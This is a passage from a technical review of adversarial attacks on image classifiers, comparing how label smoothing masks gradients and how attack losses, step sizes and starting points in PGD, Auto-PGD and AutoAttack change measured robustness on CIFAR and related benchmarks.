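| Attack | Loss | Starts | Steps and step size | Smoothing-trained | Mądry | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | cross-entropy | clean picture | 1 of $2\epsilon$ | 67.17 | 56.88 | 64.87 |
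| PGD | cross-entropy | 1 random | 10 of $\epsilon/5$ | 64.01 | 52.32 | 56.12 |
| PGD | cross-entropy | 1 random | 20 of $\epsilon/10$ | 74.83 | 51.24 | 55.09 |
| PGD | cross-entropy | 1 random | 40 of $\epsilon/20$ | 73.15 | 51.14 | 55.89 |
| PGD | margin | 1 random | 20 of $\epsilon/10$ | 74.10 | 50.73 | 53.69 |
| MultiTargeted | margin over one class at a time | 18 random | 20 of $\epsilon/10$ | 25.02 | 50.34 | 52.55 |
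| Auto-PGD | cross-entropy | 1 random | 100, adaptive | 6.86 | 49.35 | 53.15 |
| Output-diversified starts | margin | 20 diversified | 20 of $\epsilon/10$ | 0.15 | 49.13 | 52.71 |

The attack in the last row starts from points found by moving the picture to change the network's logits in a random direction. It fooled the smoothing-trained network on nearly every picture, so that network's true robust accuracy is at most 0.15%. Under ordinary PGD, its measured accuracy was about 20 points higher than that of either robust network.

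With the same steps and the same kind of start, replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss lowered accuracy by only 0.73 points, and PGD still failed. This is a little surprising, because cross-entropy's weighting is close to its worst on such a network. If every wrong class has a probability near 0.09, cross-entropy gives the strongest wrong class only about a ninth of the weight, while the margin loss gives it all the weight.

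Auto-PGD kept the cross-entropy loss but adapted the step size during the search, and accuracy fell from 74.83% to 6.86%. It also took more steps, so the drop can't be attributed to step size alone, but other results also suggest that small steps are a problem. Fu and colleagues set the step size for PGD to $2\epsilon$ divided by the number of steps, so each version could travel the same total distance. Going from 10 steps to 20 smaller ones raised the measured accuracy by nearly 11 points. Even a single large step from the clean image found more errors than 20 small ones. Small steps follow the local gradient closely, which is a disadvantage when that gradient is misleading.

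MultiTargeted both changes the loss and adds restarts, so its 25.02% doesn't show how much each contributed. Restarts alone probably have a limited effect here. A single run of 20-step PGD fooled the network on about 21% of the pictures it had classified correctly. If each new start had an independent 21% chance of success on every picture, 18 starts would reduce accuracy to about 1%. Accuracy under MultiTargeted was far higher, so random starts must nearly always fail on some pictures. The diversified starts succeeded on almost all of these with the same step size and a similar number of runs.

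A separate test also suggests that measured robustness depends on where the attack starts. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's attack looks for a small perturbation that raises the margin loss, and it can start anywhere, including outside the budget. Fu and colleagues ran it with an $\ell_2$ budget of 140/255. The network trained with smoothed labels had an accuracy of 37.83% when the attack started from the original picture and 8.49% when it started from a black image. The same change lowered the accuracy of the two adversarially trained networks by less than 1.5 percentage points each.

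Finally, they computed PGD perturbations on an ordinary network and tested the other networks on the resulting examples. The network trained with smoothed labels had 8.15% accuracy, compared with 74.83% under PGD with its own gradients, so an attacker would have done better without using those gradients. The network trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues had 85.15% accuracy on the transferred examples. The reported figure for TRADES, 88.63%, is higher than that network's clean accuracy of 84.92%, so at least one of those two numbers is doubtful.

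Fu and colleagues rank changing the starting point as most useful, then the step size, then the loss. The evidence for this network supports that ranking, except that MultiTargeted combines several changes. On the network trained with Mądry and colleagues' method, robust accuracy was between 49.13% and 52.32% under every multi-step attack, so changing the attack made much less difference.

### Smoothing as a defence

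Before these results, several papers had proposed smoothing as an alternative to adversarial training. It needs no attack during training, adds almost no computation and keeps clean accuracy high. Goibert and Dohmatob (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, put four kinds of smoothing into one framework. Each moves a share of the label from the correct class to one or more wrong classes, and the resulting loss equals ordinary cross-entropy plus a penalty on the correct class's lead over them. The share can be split equally among all the wrong classes, given only to the one with the lowest logit, given only to the one with the highest, or divided so that wrong classes with lower logits get more.

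They tested all four versions with one-step and multi-step attacks, DeepFool, and the Carlini–Wagner attack, and concluded that smoothing generally improves robustness and is competitive with adversarial training. A footnote considerably weakens this claim. They ran too few iterations of the Carlini–Wagner attack on the larger CIFAR-10 network and one of the other set-ups, and they acknowledge that more would have broken the models. They also left adversarial training out of the comparison on that CIFAR-10 network because it took too long.

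Shafahi and colleagues made a stronger case by adding Gaussian noise to the training images, and didn't claim that smoothing alone was enough. On MNIST, networks trained with smoothing of 0.2, 0.75 or 0.95 but no noise had 0.00% accuracy under 40-step PGD at a perturbation budget of 0.3. With noise, some exceeded 80%. On CIFAR-10, they trained a WideResNet-28-10 with smoothing and noise, then attacked it with 20-step PGD at 8/255, using cross-entropy and the margin loss separately.

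| Training | Clean accuracy | Cross-entropy attack | Margin attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing 0.2, noise 30, 80,000 iterations | 91.08 | 38.26 | 39.26 |
| Smoothing 0.95, noise 30, 160,000 iterations | 90.70 | 53.93 | 40.68 |
| Smoothing 0.95, noise 40, 320,000 iterations | 86.12 | 46.82 | 19.27 |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.25 | 45.84 | 46.90 |

The noise figures are standard deviations on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. The network in the second row is 8 points more robust than the adversarially trained one under cross-entropy, but 6 points less robust under the margin loss. So with heavy smoothing, which training method appears more robust depends on the attack loss. With smoothing of 0.2, the two attacks differ by only a point.

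A likely reason is that, on a heavily smoothed network, the cross-entropy gradient pushes the image almost equally toward all nine wrong classes. But the network that Fu and colleagues trained had nearly the same problem, and the margin loss didn't help there. Perhaps training with noise makes the gradient near the image more reliable, letting PGD benefit from a better loss, but none of these experiments tests that explanation.

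Shafahi and colleagues checked for gradient masking in a network trained with noise and logit squeezing, a penalty on the size of the logits that is closely related to smoothing. An attack with no limit on the perturbation reduced the network's accuracy to zero, as it should, and plots of the loss around eight pictures looked smooth. Nine random restarts lowered the accuracy from 52.30% to 49.86%, and increasing PGD to 1,000 steps lowered it to 40.94%. They describe these declines as slight, but the last result is below the 45.84% that they list for adversarial training under 20 steps, and they concede that the network is less robust to such strong attacks. The 52.30% figure overstated the network's robustness by at least 11 points, even though the network had passed two common checks for gradient masking.

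Jin, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, tested label smoothing without added noise. They trained ResNet-18 networks, which are smaller than those above, with label smoothing of 0.74. Every attack in the table had a budget of 8/255, a step size of one tenth of the budget, and five restarts from points close to the clean image.

| Attack | Smoothing alone | Adversarial training | Both |
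|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.15 | 86.47 | 88.31 |
| Cross-entropy, 10 steps | 46.12 | 48.87 | 53.22 |
| Cross-entropy, 20 steps | 23.11 | 44.61 | 47.40 |
| Cross-entropy, 40 steps | 6.26 | 43.03 | 44.79 |
| Margin, 40 steps | 9.28 | 43.63 | 43.75 |

Smoothing alone looks almost as good as adversarial training after ten attack steps, but nearly all of its advantage is gone after forty. The extra steps strengthened the attack because Jin and colleagues kept the step size fixed, so a longer attack could move the input further. Cross-entropy was also 3 points stronger than the margin loss on this network, the reverse of what Shafahi and colleagues found with heavy smoothing and noise.

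Random search gave direct evidence of masking. It is normally a very weak attack, so it should find almost nothing that PGD misses. Jin and colleagues tried 10,000 random perturbations on each image that gradient attacks had failed to break. This broke about 15% of these images on the network trained with smoothing, and none on a network that had only adversarial training.

### Why the gradient misleads

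Jin and colleagues also measured how far networks trained with entropy maximisation depart from a linear approximation. This method is closely related to label smoothing and adds a term to the training loss that favours uncertain predictions. Label smoothing penalises the KL divergence from the uniform distribution to the prediction, while entropy maximisation penalises the same divergence with its arguments reversed.

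For 2,000 test pictures, they computed the correct class's lead and the norm of the logits' gradient, which limits how fast a small change to the picture can move the logits. Dividing the lead by the norm gives a rough, linear estimate of robustness. They then measured how far the actual change in the logits under attack departed from the change predicted by the gradient. A departure of 5 means that the prediction error is five times as large as the predicted change. The last column gives accuracy under 20-step PGD with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5.

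| Training | Lead | Gradient norm | Lead divided by norm (average) | Departure from linear | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.55 | 72.26 | 0.19 | 4.4 | 0.3% |
| Entropy maximisation | 1.31 | 3.44 | 2.81 | 52.5 | 16.6% |
| Adversarial | 6.12 | 10.69 | 0.64 | 4.6 | 59.1% |
| Both | 1.12 | 0.84 | 2.99 | 5.4 | 61.4% |

The linear estimate is nearly the same for the second and fourth networks, yet their accuracies differ by 45 percentage points. Entropy maximisation flattened the logits near the clean image but not across the whole perturbation budget, so the small gradient at the clean image is a poor guide to how the logits behave a short distance away. This explanation fits the behaviour of the networks trained with smoothed labels well. Large steps, distant starts and another network's gradients all help the attack get beyond the flat region. Changing the loss doesn't help,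 because all the losses compared use the same logit gradients at the same point.

Linxi Jiang and colleagues had proposed a related explanation, imbalanced gradients. The margin loss has two terms, the highest wrong-class logit and the negative of the correct-class logit. If one term's gradient is much larger than the other's, it dominates the step and can push the attack in a poor direction. Jiang and colleagues list smoothing among the causes. Fu and colleagues consider this explanation too absolute and object that Jiang and colleagues don't explain how smoothing produces the imbalance.

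Imbalance between the two gradients can't mislead the attack by itself. In a linear network, the sum of the two gradients gives the best direction however unequal they are. The larger gradient misleads the attack only if it soon shrinks. For example, the rival's logit might rise steeply for the first fraction of the perturbation budget and then level off, while the correct logit would have fallen steadily in another direction. Imbalanced gradients therefore seem to be a special case of the departure from linearity that Jin and colleagues measured.

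### Mask-AT

Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Guidance Through Surrogate*, built Mask-AT, a training method that masks gradients on purpose. For each training image, it adds uniform noise several times larger than the perturbation budget, takes one gradient-sign step from there, and clips the result back into the budget. It then trains on this image with a smoothed label.

A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with noise up to six times the budget and no label smoothing had about 0% accuracy under 20-step PGD, which showed that the training had failed. When Naseer and colleagues reduced the correct class's share of the label to 0.25 and changed nothing else, measured accuracy rose to about 75%. Most of the masking disappeared when they replaced the single-step attack in training with a ten-step attack.

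Their explanation is less convincing than the experiment. They argue that smoothed labels weaken the gradients used in training because the difference between prediction and label is always smaller than with one-hot labels. This isn't always true for the correct class. A prediction of 0.97 differs from a one-hot label by 0.03 but from a smoothed target of 0.25 by 0.72. The attacker also uses the one-hot label, so the differences that weight the logit gradients are large on a low-confidence network. The attack must therefore be weaker because of how the logits respond to the pixels.

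To expose the masking, Naseer and colleagues used G-PGA, an attack guided by a surrogate network with either standard or adversarial training. G-PGA uses the surrogate's logits to rescale the target network's logits before computing cross-entropy. A second loss term moves the target's logits towards the surrogate's and away from their own clean values. Like a transferred attack, G-PGA uses the surrogate's gradients, but it keeps testing the perturbation on the target. The results below are for WideResNets at 8/255.

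| Training | Dataset | Clean | Cross-entropy, 100 steps | Margin, 100 steps | G-PGA, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask-AT | CIFAR-10 | 93.4 | 72.9 | 64.6 | 29.7 |
| Mask-AT | CIFAR-100 | 74.2 | 39.5 | 25.2 | 1.6 |
| Mądry method with smoothing | CIFAR-10 | 86.2 | 46.8 | 45.8 | 44.7 |
| TRADES with smoothing | CIFAR-10 | 86.0 | 53.1 | 52.0 | 51.9 |

Here the margin loss lowered measured robustness by 8 points on CIFAR-10 and 14 on CIFAR-100, but changing the loss without using a surrogate still left most of the false robustness. The 29.7% is also only an upper bound. It fell from 41.2% as the attack went from 10 to 50 steps, so more steps might lower it further.

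### Smoothing inside adversarial training

The last two rows of that table suggest that smoothing behaves differently when training also includes a multi-step attack. In each row, the three attacks' results differ by no more than about two points, so there is little sign of masking, but there is also little sign of a benefit. Without smoothing, G-PGA gave 44.0% for the Mądry method and 52.8% for TRADES. Smoothing of 0.5 raised one figure by 0.7 points and lowered the other by 0.9. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* had earlier reported a similar result, which Naseer and colleagues summarise as moderate smoothing improving robustness and too much reducing it.

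Jin and colleagues found larger gains, but these shrank as the attack became stronger. Adding smoothing to adversarial training raised accuracy by 4.4 points under ten steps of cross-entropy PGD, 1.8 points under forty steps, and 0.1 points under forty steps with the margin loss. At a budget of 16/255, the gain under the margin loss was still 6.4 points, from 10.66% to 17.09%. Some of that gain may be real, but Jin and colleagues trained without early stopping, which usually makes plain adversarial training less robust. Smoothing may therefore have partly made up for overfitting that early stopping would have prevented.

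They also ran a rare test of PGD with a smoothed label in the attack loss, on networks that combined adversarial training with entropy maximisation. For each attack, they searched for the best amount of smoothing between 0 and 1. The best setting succeeded more often than ordinary cross-entropy and lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 to 45.05%. The weights imply a gain for networks with such low-confidence predictions. The margin loss lowered accuracy slightly further, to 44.52% in 40 steps.

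Gowal and colleagues tried label smoothing in adversarial training with extra images labeled by another classifier. They expected smoothing to limit the harm from wrong labels, but no setting improved the results.

### Training against a different attack loss

Changing the attack loss used in adversarial training also changes the trained network. Gowal and colleagues trained WideResNet-28-10 networks on CIFAR-10 with each combination of two training objectives (ordinary adversarial training and TRADES) and three attack losses. They tested the networks with 40-step PGD on the margin loss and with a stronger combination of MultiTargeted and Auto-PGD, the latter run with two losses.

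| Objective | Loss of the training attack | Clean | Weaker test | Stronger test | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Cross-entropy | 84.85 | 53.87 | 50.80 | 3.07 |
| Adversarial training | KL | 88.21 | 50.67 | 48.53 | 2.14 |
| Adversarial training | Margin | 85.12 | 54.72 | 48.79 | 5.93 |
| TRADES | Cross-entropy | 83.01 | 54.19 | 52.76 | 1.43 |
| TRADES | KL | 82.74 | 53.85 | 51.91 | 1.94 |
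| TRADES | Margin | 81.60 | 54.47 | 51.28 | 3.19 |

Ordinary adversarial training with the margin loss gives the highest accuracy of all six in the weaker test, but in the stronger test it is 2 points behind cross-entropy and level with KL. When Gowal and colleagues repeated the experiment with 500,000 extra images, the margin-trained network's drop between the weaker and stronger tests grew to 6.35 points, from 61.53% to 55.18%. They interpret this as gradient masking.

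The weaker test used this network's training loss, so training may have taught the network to resist that particular search. This also makes the comparison slightly unfair, because the other networks faced a loss they hadn't trained against. Testing each one with its own training loss might have produced larger drops for them too. The stronger test avoids this problem by combining several losses, so its ranking is more trustworthy. Ten repeated runs of the cross-entropy version varied by about 0.23 points, so that version's 2-point lead is unlikely to be chance, but the 0.26-point difference between KL and margin is too small to be meaningful.

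Of the three versions of ordinary adversarial training, training against KL gave the highest clean accuracy (88.21%), the lowest robust accuracy and the smallest drop. This is expected from a weaker training attack. The network learns from easier perturbations, so it classifies clean pictures better but is less robust, and PGD detects the lower robustness. KL did relatively better within TRADES, and with the extra pictures it beat cross-entropy by 59.45% to 58.98%.

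Changing the training objective can also mask gradients, even if the attack loss stays the same. MART (Misclassification Aware Adversarial Training) changes the objective to treat correctly and incorrectly classified pictures differently. Gowal and colleagues found that it tends to produce moderate masking against weak attacks. In their most extreme case, a very large network (WideResNet-70-16) trained with the extra pictures had 71.08% accuracy under 20-step PGD but 60.63% under the stronger test.

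A gap of that size can affect training as well as the final reported robustness. Gowal and colleagues, like many others, keep the version of each network that scores best against an attack on separate validation images. If that attack is weak, this can mean keeping a version with masked gradients instead of a more robust one. They therefore recommend using strong attacks both to choose the version and to run the final test.

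## Margin-based losses and the measured gaps between attacks

Most of the attacks that exposed masked gradients in the previous section replaced cross-entropy with a loss built on the margin. The simplest is the margin loss, often called the Carlini–Wagner (CW) loss, which is the highest wrong-class logit minus the correct-class logit. It puts all its weight on the highest-scoring wrong class, so lower-scoring wrong classes don't affect the direction in which the attack changes the image. That weight stays at 1 however confident the network is, which removes the saturation that can stop cross-entropy PGD.

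### What the DLR loss adds

The margin still depends on the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein point out that an extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient too, and they propose the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss to prevent this:

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here $z_{\pi_1}$ is the highest logit and $z_{\pi_3}$ the third-highest. Multiplying all the logits by a positive constant scales the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so the loss stays the same. The loss lies between −1 and 0 for a correctly classified image and is positive for a misclassified one.

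Because PGD's sign steps ignore the size of the gradient, scale invariance should matter only when a rescaling is extreme enough to cause underflow. The more important difference is that the denominator changes with the picture. Let $r$ be the correct class's lead over the runner-up divided by its lead over the third class. While the picture is correctly classified, the loss is simply $-r$, and its gradient is

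$$\frac{1}{z_y-z_{\pi_3}}\Big[\nabla(z_{\pi_2}-z_y)-r\,\nabla(z_{\pi_3}-z_y)\Big]$$

PGD therefore moves towards the runner-up and away from the third class. In the hesitant prediction used earlier (0.60 on the correct class and 0.25 on the runner-up), the correct class leads the runner-up by 0.88 logits and the third class by 3.47, so the push away from the third class is a quarter as strong as the push towards the runner-up. For the confident prediction (0.97 and 0.02), it is 58% as strong.

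Croce and Hein intended this bias because it favours points where two classes are nearly tied and the third has a much lower logit. But early in an attack, if the runner-up and the third class have almost equal logits, $r$ is close to 1, the terms for the correct logit nearly cancel, and the step mostly separates two wrong classes. Near the decision boundary, $r$ approaches 0 and DLR behaves like the margin loss.

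### Targeted losses

The margin loss targets the wrong class with the highest current score, which the attack may not be able to reach. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* illustrates this with a linear classifier that has two inputs and three classes. With the printed weights and the paper's $\ell_2$ budget of 0.4, neither wrong class can outscore the correct one, but the example works with a budget of 0.6.

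The correct class then starts 0.55 logits ahead of one wrong class and 0.59 ahead of the other. With the margin loss, the attack moves towards the closer wrong class and stops at the edge of the budget, where that class is still 0.09 logits behind the correct one. The other wrong class could have exceeded the correct class by 0.12 logits within the same budget. Cross-entropy gives weight to both wrong classes, so the attack gradually moves towards the reachable one and finds an error.

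Targeted attacks such as BETA and MultiTargeted avoid the problem by raising $z_t-z_y$ for one chosen wrong class $t$ at a time. MultiTargeted divides its steps into equal runs, each with a different target. The targeted version of DLR is

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t=-\frac{z_y-z_t}{z_{\pi_1}-\tfrac12(z_{\pi_3}+z_{\pi_4})}$$

The new denominator is needed because, with the old one, the numerator and denominator would be identical when the target ranks third. The loss would then be −1 everywhere nearby, and its gradient would be zero.

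Croce and Hein compared untargeted DLR with five random restarts against targeted DLR aimed at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the clean image. The targeted attack was stronger in 35 of 36 cases on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. It lowered accuracy under attack from 54.04% to 53.10% on the TRADES network and from 46.03% to 44.28% on the network of Mądry and colleagues. Nine runs take more computation than five, so the choice of loss may not explain the whole difference. On MNIST, the untargeted attack was stronger on six of nine networks, even with fewer runs.

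### Auto-PGD's step size

Most recent comparisons of losses use Auto-PGD, which adjusts the step size during the attack. It starts with a step size of $2\epsilon$, large enough to move a pixel value from one edge of the $\ell_\infty$ budget to the other. From the second step on, each update combines three quarters of the usual PGD step with a quarter of the previous update.

At fixed checkpoints, Auto-PGD decides whether to halve the step size. It does so in either of two situations:

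- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss;
- the step size was not halved at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since then.

After halving the step size, the search returns to the point with the highest loss so far. The user chooses only the number of steps. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, and a search that halves its step size at every checkpoint ends at $\epsilon/128$. The checkpoints are far apart early on so that the attack can explore the perturbation budget, and closer together later so that it can refine what it has found.

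Auto-PGD's step-size rule depends on whether the loss increased, not by how much. It therefore works with losses of very different scales, as long as changes in the loss are large enough to register in floating-point arithmetic.

### The four parts of AutoAttack

AutoAttack combines two Auto-PGD attacks with two older methods:

1. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, in a single run of 100 steps.
2. Auto-PGD with targeted DLR, with 100 steps for each of nine target classes.
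3. Targeted FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that reaches an error. At each step it approximates the boundary between the correct class and a target as a flat surface. It also uses nine targets and 100 steps for each.
4. Square Attack, a random search that sees only the network's output scores and uses no gradients. It may query the network up to 5,000 times per picture.

As Croce and colleagues describe, each attack runs only on the pictures that the earlier ones failed to break. On well-behaved adversarially trained networks, targeted DLR does nearly all the work. Croce and Hein measured each part separately on the full CIFAR-10 test set, with these results in percent accuracy:

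| Network | Cross-entropy | Targeted DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| TRADES | 55.28 | 53.10 | 53.45 | 59.43 | 53.08 |
| Rice and colleagues | 57.00 | 53.43 | 53.83 | 61.37 | 53.42 |

Adding the other three attacks lowers the robust accuracy measured with targeted DLR by at most 0.24 points here. They are included for networks on which one method fails badly. Across the deterministic networks that Croce and Hein tested, targeted DLR was always less than 12 points behind the best single attack, while cross-entropy was 89 points behind on one network.

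### The gaps in 2020

Croce and Hein also ran attacks with the cross-entropy, margin and untargeted DLR losses on 43 networks trained for $\ell_\infty$ robustness, using 100 steps and five restarts for each. The table gives average accuracy in percent. The fixed-step row uses the best of the six fixed-step versions they tried.

| Search | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum, step $\epsilon/4$ | 54.84 | 50.42 | 50.47 |
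| Auto-PGD | 54.00 | 49.46 | 48.53 |

Replacing cross-entropy lowered the average by four to six points, compared with one or two for the better step-size rule. With fixed steps, the margin loss and DLR were level on average. On individual networks, the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better, so DLR's main advantage was that its worst shortfall was smaller. The losses hardly differed on networks trained for $\ell_2$ robustness.

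These averages are a poor guide to any one network because a few defences that mask their gradients strongly affect them. Croce and Hein report results for both cross-entropy and targeted DLR on 25 CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255. The mean gap between the two losses is 12.2 points but the median is 2.95, so about three points is a better expectation for a typical adversarially trained network.

The plain margin loss is sometimes stronger than DLR. *Alternating Objectives* ran attacks of 100 fixed-size steps from the clean image on 25 robust networks, and the margin loss was stronger than DLR on every one, by 0.03 to 1.5 points. Cross-entropy was stronger than DLR on six of them. Which of the two margin-based losses is stronger depends on the search as well as the network.

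### The gaps on recent networks

Newer networks show the same ordering with less interference from masking. Al-Najjar and Jelasity attacked WideResNets that Zekai Wang and colleagues had trained with extra images from a diffusion model, and reported the results in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, a study for the ESANN symposium in April 2026. Each Auto-PGD attack used 100 steps and a single start, and the times are for one Nvidia H100 GPU. The budget is 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$ except in the last row, where it is 128/255 in $\ell_2$.

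| Dataset (classes) | WideResNet | Clean | Cross-entropy | DLR | Targeted DLR | Seconds, DLR | Seconds, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10) | 28-10 | 92.44 | 70.28 | 68.23 | 67.29 | 276 | 1,938 |
| CIFAR-10 (10) | 70-16 | 93.26 | 73.48 | 71.61 | 70.73 | 1,374 | 9,897 |
| SVHN (10) | 28-10 | 95.56 | 68.27 | 66.21 | 64.02 | 739 | 4,965 |
| CIFAR-100 (100) | 28-10 | 72.58 | 44.06 | 39.59 | 38.81 | 216 | 1,241 |
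| CIFAR-100 (100) | 70-16 | 75.22 | 48.12 | 43.92 | 42.70 | 1,103 | 6,343 |
| Tiny ImageNet (200) | 28-10 | 65.19 | 37.43 | 32.52 | 31.28 | 647 | 3,294 |
| CIFAR-10 (10), $\ell_2$ | 28-10 | 95.16 | 84.45 | 83.86 | 83.63 | 289 | 2,339 |

(SVHN is a collection of house-number digits photographed from the street.)

Cross-entropy and untargeted DLR take the same time to within a few seconds, so the better result takes no extra time. Targeted DLR uses nine targets but takes only five to eight times as long, probably because later targets need to run only on pictures that earlier ones failed to break. That would also explain why the ratio is lowest on Tiny ImageNet, where fewer pictures remain correctly classified.

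Targeted DLR alone is about as strong as AutoAttack on these networks. RobustBench lists the smaller CIFAR-10 network at 67.31% under AutoAttack, compared with 67.29% under targeted DLR here, and the smaller CIFAR-100 network at 38.83%, compared with 38.81%. Stronger attacks have lowered accuracy only slightly further. The lowest known accuracy for that CIFAR-100 network is 38.77%, and adding MultiTargeted to AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy by 0.01 to 0.13 percentage points.

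As of April 2026, a WideResNet-94-16 trained with 300 million synthetic images led the CIFAR-10 leaderboard for $\ell_\infty$ attacks, with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% under AutoAttack. The second-place entry scored higher under AutoAttack, at 75.28%, but an attack adapted to it lowered its accuracy to 73.10%. On CIFAR-100, the larger network in the table above was still first, with 42.67% under AutoAttack and 42.66% under the best known attack. Neighbouring entries on these leaderboards often differ by less than a point, so a change of loss that shifts measured accuracy by three points can reorder them.

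### Does the gap grow with the number of classes?

In the 2026 results, switching from cross-entropy to untargeted DLR lowers accuracy by about 2 points on the $\ell_\infty$ networks with ten classes and by 4.2 to 4.9 points on those with 100 or 200 classes. SVHN fits this pattern, although its gap to targeted DLR is wider than CIFAR-10's.

One possible explanation is based on the weights, but it is a conjecture. Suppose a network with a hundred classes gives the correct class 0.40, the main rival 0.20 and the other 98 classes a combined 0.40. Cross-entropy puts only a third of its weight on the main rival, compared with 63% for the hesitant ten-class prediction, while the margin loss puts all its weight there in both cases. The bound on the mismatch between cross-entropy and the margin is also looser, at 4.6 logits for a hundred classes instead of 2.2 for ten.

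Other measurements suggest that the number of classes isn't the only cause. *Alternating Objectives* includes four ImageNet networks with a thousand classes, tested at 4/255. Accuracy under cross-entropy and the margin loss was identical on one network and differed by 0.04, 1.16 and 2.18 points on the other three. In *DARD*, Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks with 20-step PGD and AutoAttack. Accuracy was 3.05 points lower under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 (49.68% to 46.63%) and 2.94 points lower on CIFAR-100 (23.79% to 20.85%). AutoAttack changes more than the loss, but the gap was nearly the same with ten times as many classes.

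Training method probably affects the gap between attacks at least as much as the number of classes does. Two networks with the same number of classes can spread their probability very differently, and this spread weakens the cross-entropy attack. A fair test would be to train networks by one method on versions of the same dataset with more or fewer classes, then record both the gap and the probability on minor classes.

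### Switching losses during one attack

The switching attack in *Alternating Objectives* runs 50 steps with one loss, then 50 more with another, continuing from the point it has reached. On the TRADES network, robust accuracy was 55.47% under cross-entropy alone, 54.21% under the margin loss alone, and 53.45% under cross-entropy followed by the margin loss.

On the 15 CIFAR-10 networks, this combination lowered accuracy by an average of 1.05 points compared with the better of the two losses alone. Among the other combinations, switching from the margin loss to DLR changed almost nothing, presumably because the two are similar. Using all three losses in turn was only marginally better than using two.

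The paper also reports two separate 50-step runs, one with each loss, counting an image as broken if either run succeeded. This took the same number of steps and achieved about 0.77 of the 1.05 points. Most of the benefit therefore comes from trying two losses, and the remaining quarter comes from continuing where the other loss stopped. A weighted sum of the losses did worse than either approach. When the loss changed, the distance between successive points rose sharply, which suggests that the switch gets the search moving again after it has settled.

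Starting with cross-entropy and finishing with DLR was stronger than the reverse order on all 15 networks, by 0.28 to 0.91 points. The gradients plausibly explain this, although the paper doesn't test the explanation. At the start, cross-entropy lowers the correct class's logit relative to all the others without singling one out, whereas DLR can waste steps separating the runner-up from the third class. Near the decision boundary, DLR concentrates on the class closest to overtaking the correct one, while cross-entropy still pushes towards less likely classes.

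Al-Najjar and Jelasity make a much smaller change to Auto-PGD. As they describe it, the initial phase computes one gradient before the main loop (averaged over several passes if the network is randomised), so the loss in that phase decides only the first step. That step is large, though. At $2\epsilon$, it sends nearly every pixel value to an edge of the $\ell_\infty$ budget. Their Variant A uses cross-entropy for this step and DLR afterwards, and Variant B does the opposite. The results for the WideResNet-28-10 networks at 8/255 are:

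| First step | Remaining steps | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy | 70.28 | 44.06 | 37.43 |
| DLR | Cross-entropy (Variant B) | 69.55 | 43.01 | 36.45 |
| DLR | DLR | 68.23 | 39.59 | 32.52 |
| Cross-entropy | DLR (Variant A) | 67.67 | 39.00 | 31.44 |

They conclude that cross-entropy is the better loss for the first step and DLR for the rest. Their results support DLR for the later steps well, but not cross-entropy for the first. When the main loop uses cross-entropy, starting with DLR gives the stronger attack on all eight networks for which they report both versions. Using a different loss for the first step than for the main loop helps, and Variant A beats Variant B mainly because it uses DLR for the other 99 steps.

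Auto-PGD stores the highest loss found so far and returns to the point that produced it when it halves the step size. Cross-entropy is never negative, while DLR is never positive on a correctly classified image. An implementation that switches from one loss to the other therefore has to recompute the stored value, or the search may keep returning to where it began. Al-Najjar and Jelasity don't mention recomputing it, so it is uncertain exactly what Variant A changes.

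Their strongest version, Variant A+, adds a few steps before DLR takes over. These steps maximise the negative of targeted DLR, with the tenth-ranked class as the target. This loss is the correct class's lead over the target divided by its lead over the third and fourth classes. Although a wider lead over the target would increase the ratio, the easiest way to increase it is to shrink the denominator. Following the loss's gradient lowers the correct logit as well as the target's, and raises those of the third and fourth classes. The attack switches to ordinary DLR once the tenth-ranked class is stable from one step to the next.

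Variant A+ gave a robust accuracy of 67.44% on CIFAR-10 in 275 seconds, while targeted DLR gave 67.29% in 1,938 seconds. Across all 12 networks, A+ was 0.01 to 0.70 points weaker than the targeted attack. Its speed advantage depends on using a single start. On the four networks where Al-Najjar and Jelasity gave the untargeted attacks five restarts, the targeted attack took less than twice as long.

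They recommend replacing untargeted DLR with Variant A or A+ in AutoAttack. But the standard AutoAttack for deterministic networks already uses targeted DLR, and their results suggest that the replacement would add little to it. Combined with targeted DLR, cross-entropy gives 67.31% on the smaller CIFAR-10 network and Variant A+ gives 67.25%. The new attack is more useful where a targeted attack is too slow, such as when checking a network repeatedly during training.

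### Several losses at once

Guo, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *MOS-Attack*, use many losses simultaneously instead of one after another. They treat the attack as a multi-objective problem, in which no single perturbation need maximise every loss. The attack therefore searches for a small set of $K$ perturbations that between them make all $m$ losses high. For each loss $f_i$, it takes the best value that any perturbation in the set achieves, and then tries to raise the lowest of these values:

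$$\max_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_K}\ \min_i\ \max_k\ f_i(\delta_k)$$

Maxima and minima make the gradient jump, so the attack replaces both with smooth approximations:

$$g=-\mu\log\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{f_i(\delta_k)/\mu}\Big)^{-1}$$

A smaller $\mu$ brings the approximation closer to the original. Auto-PGD then raises $g$ by updating all the perturbations together.

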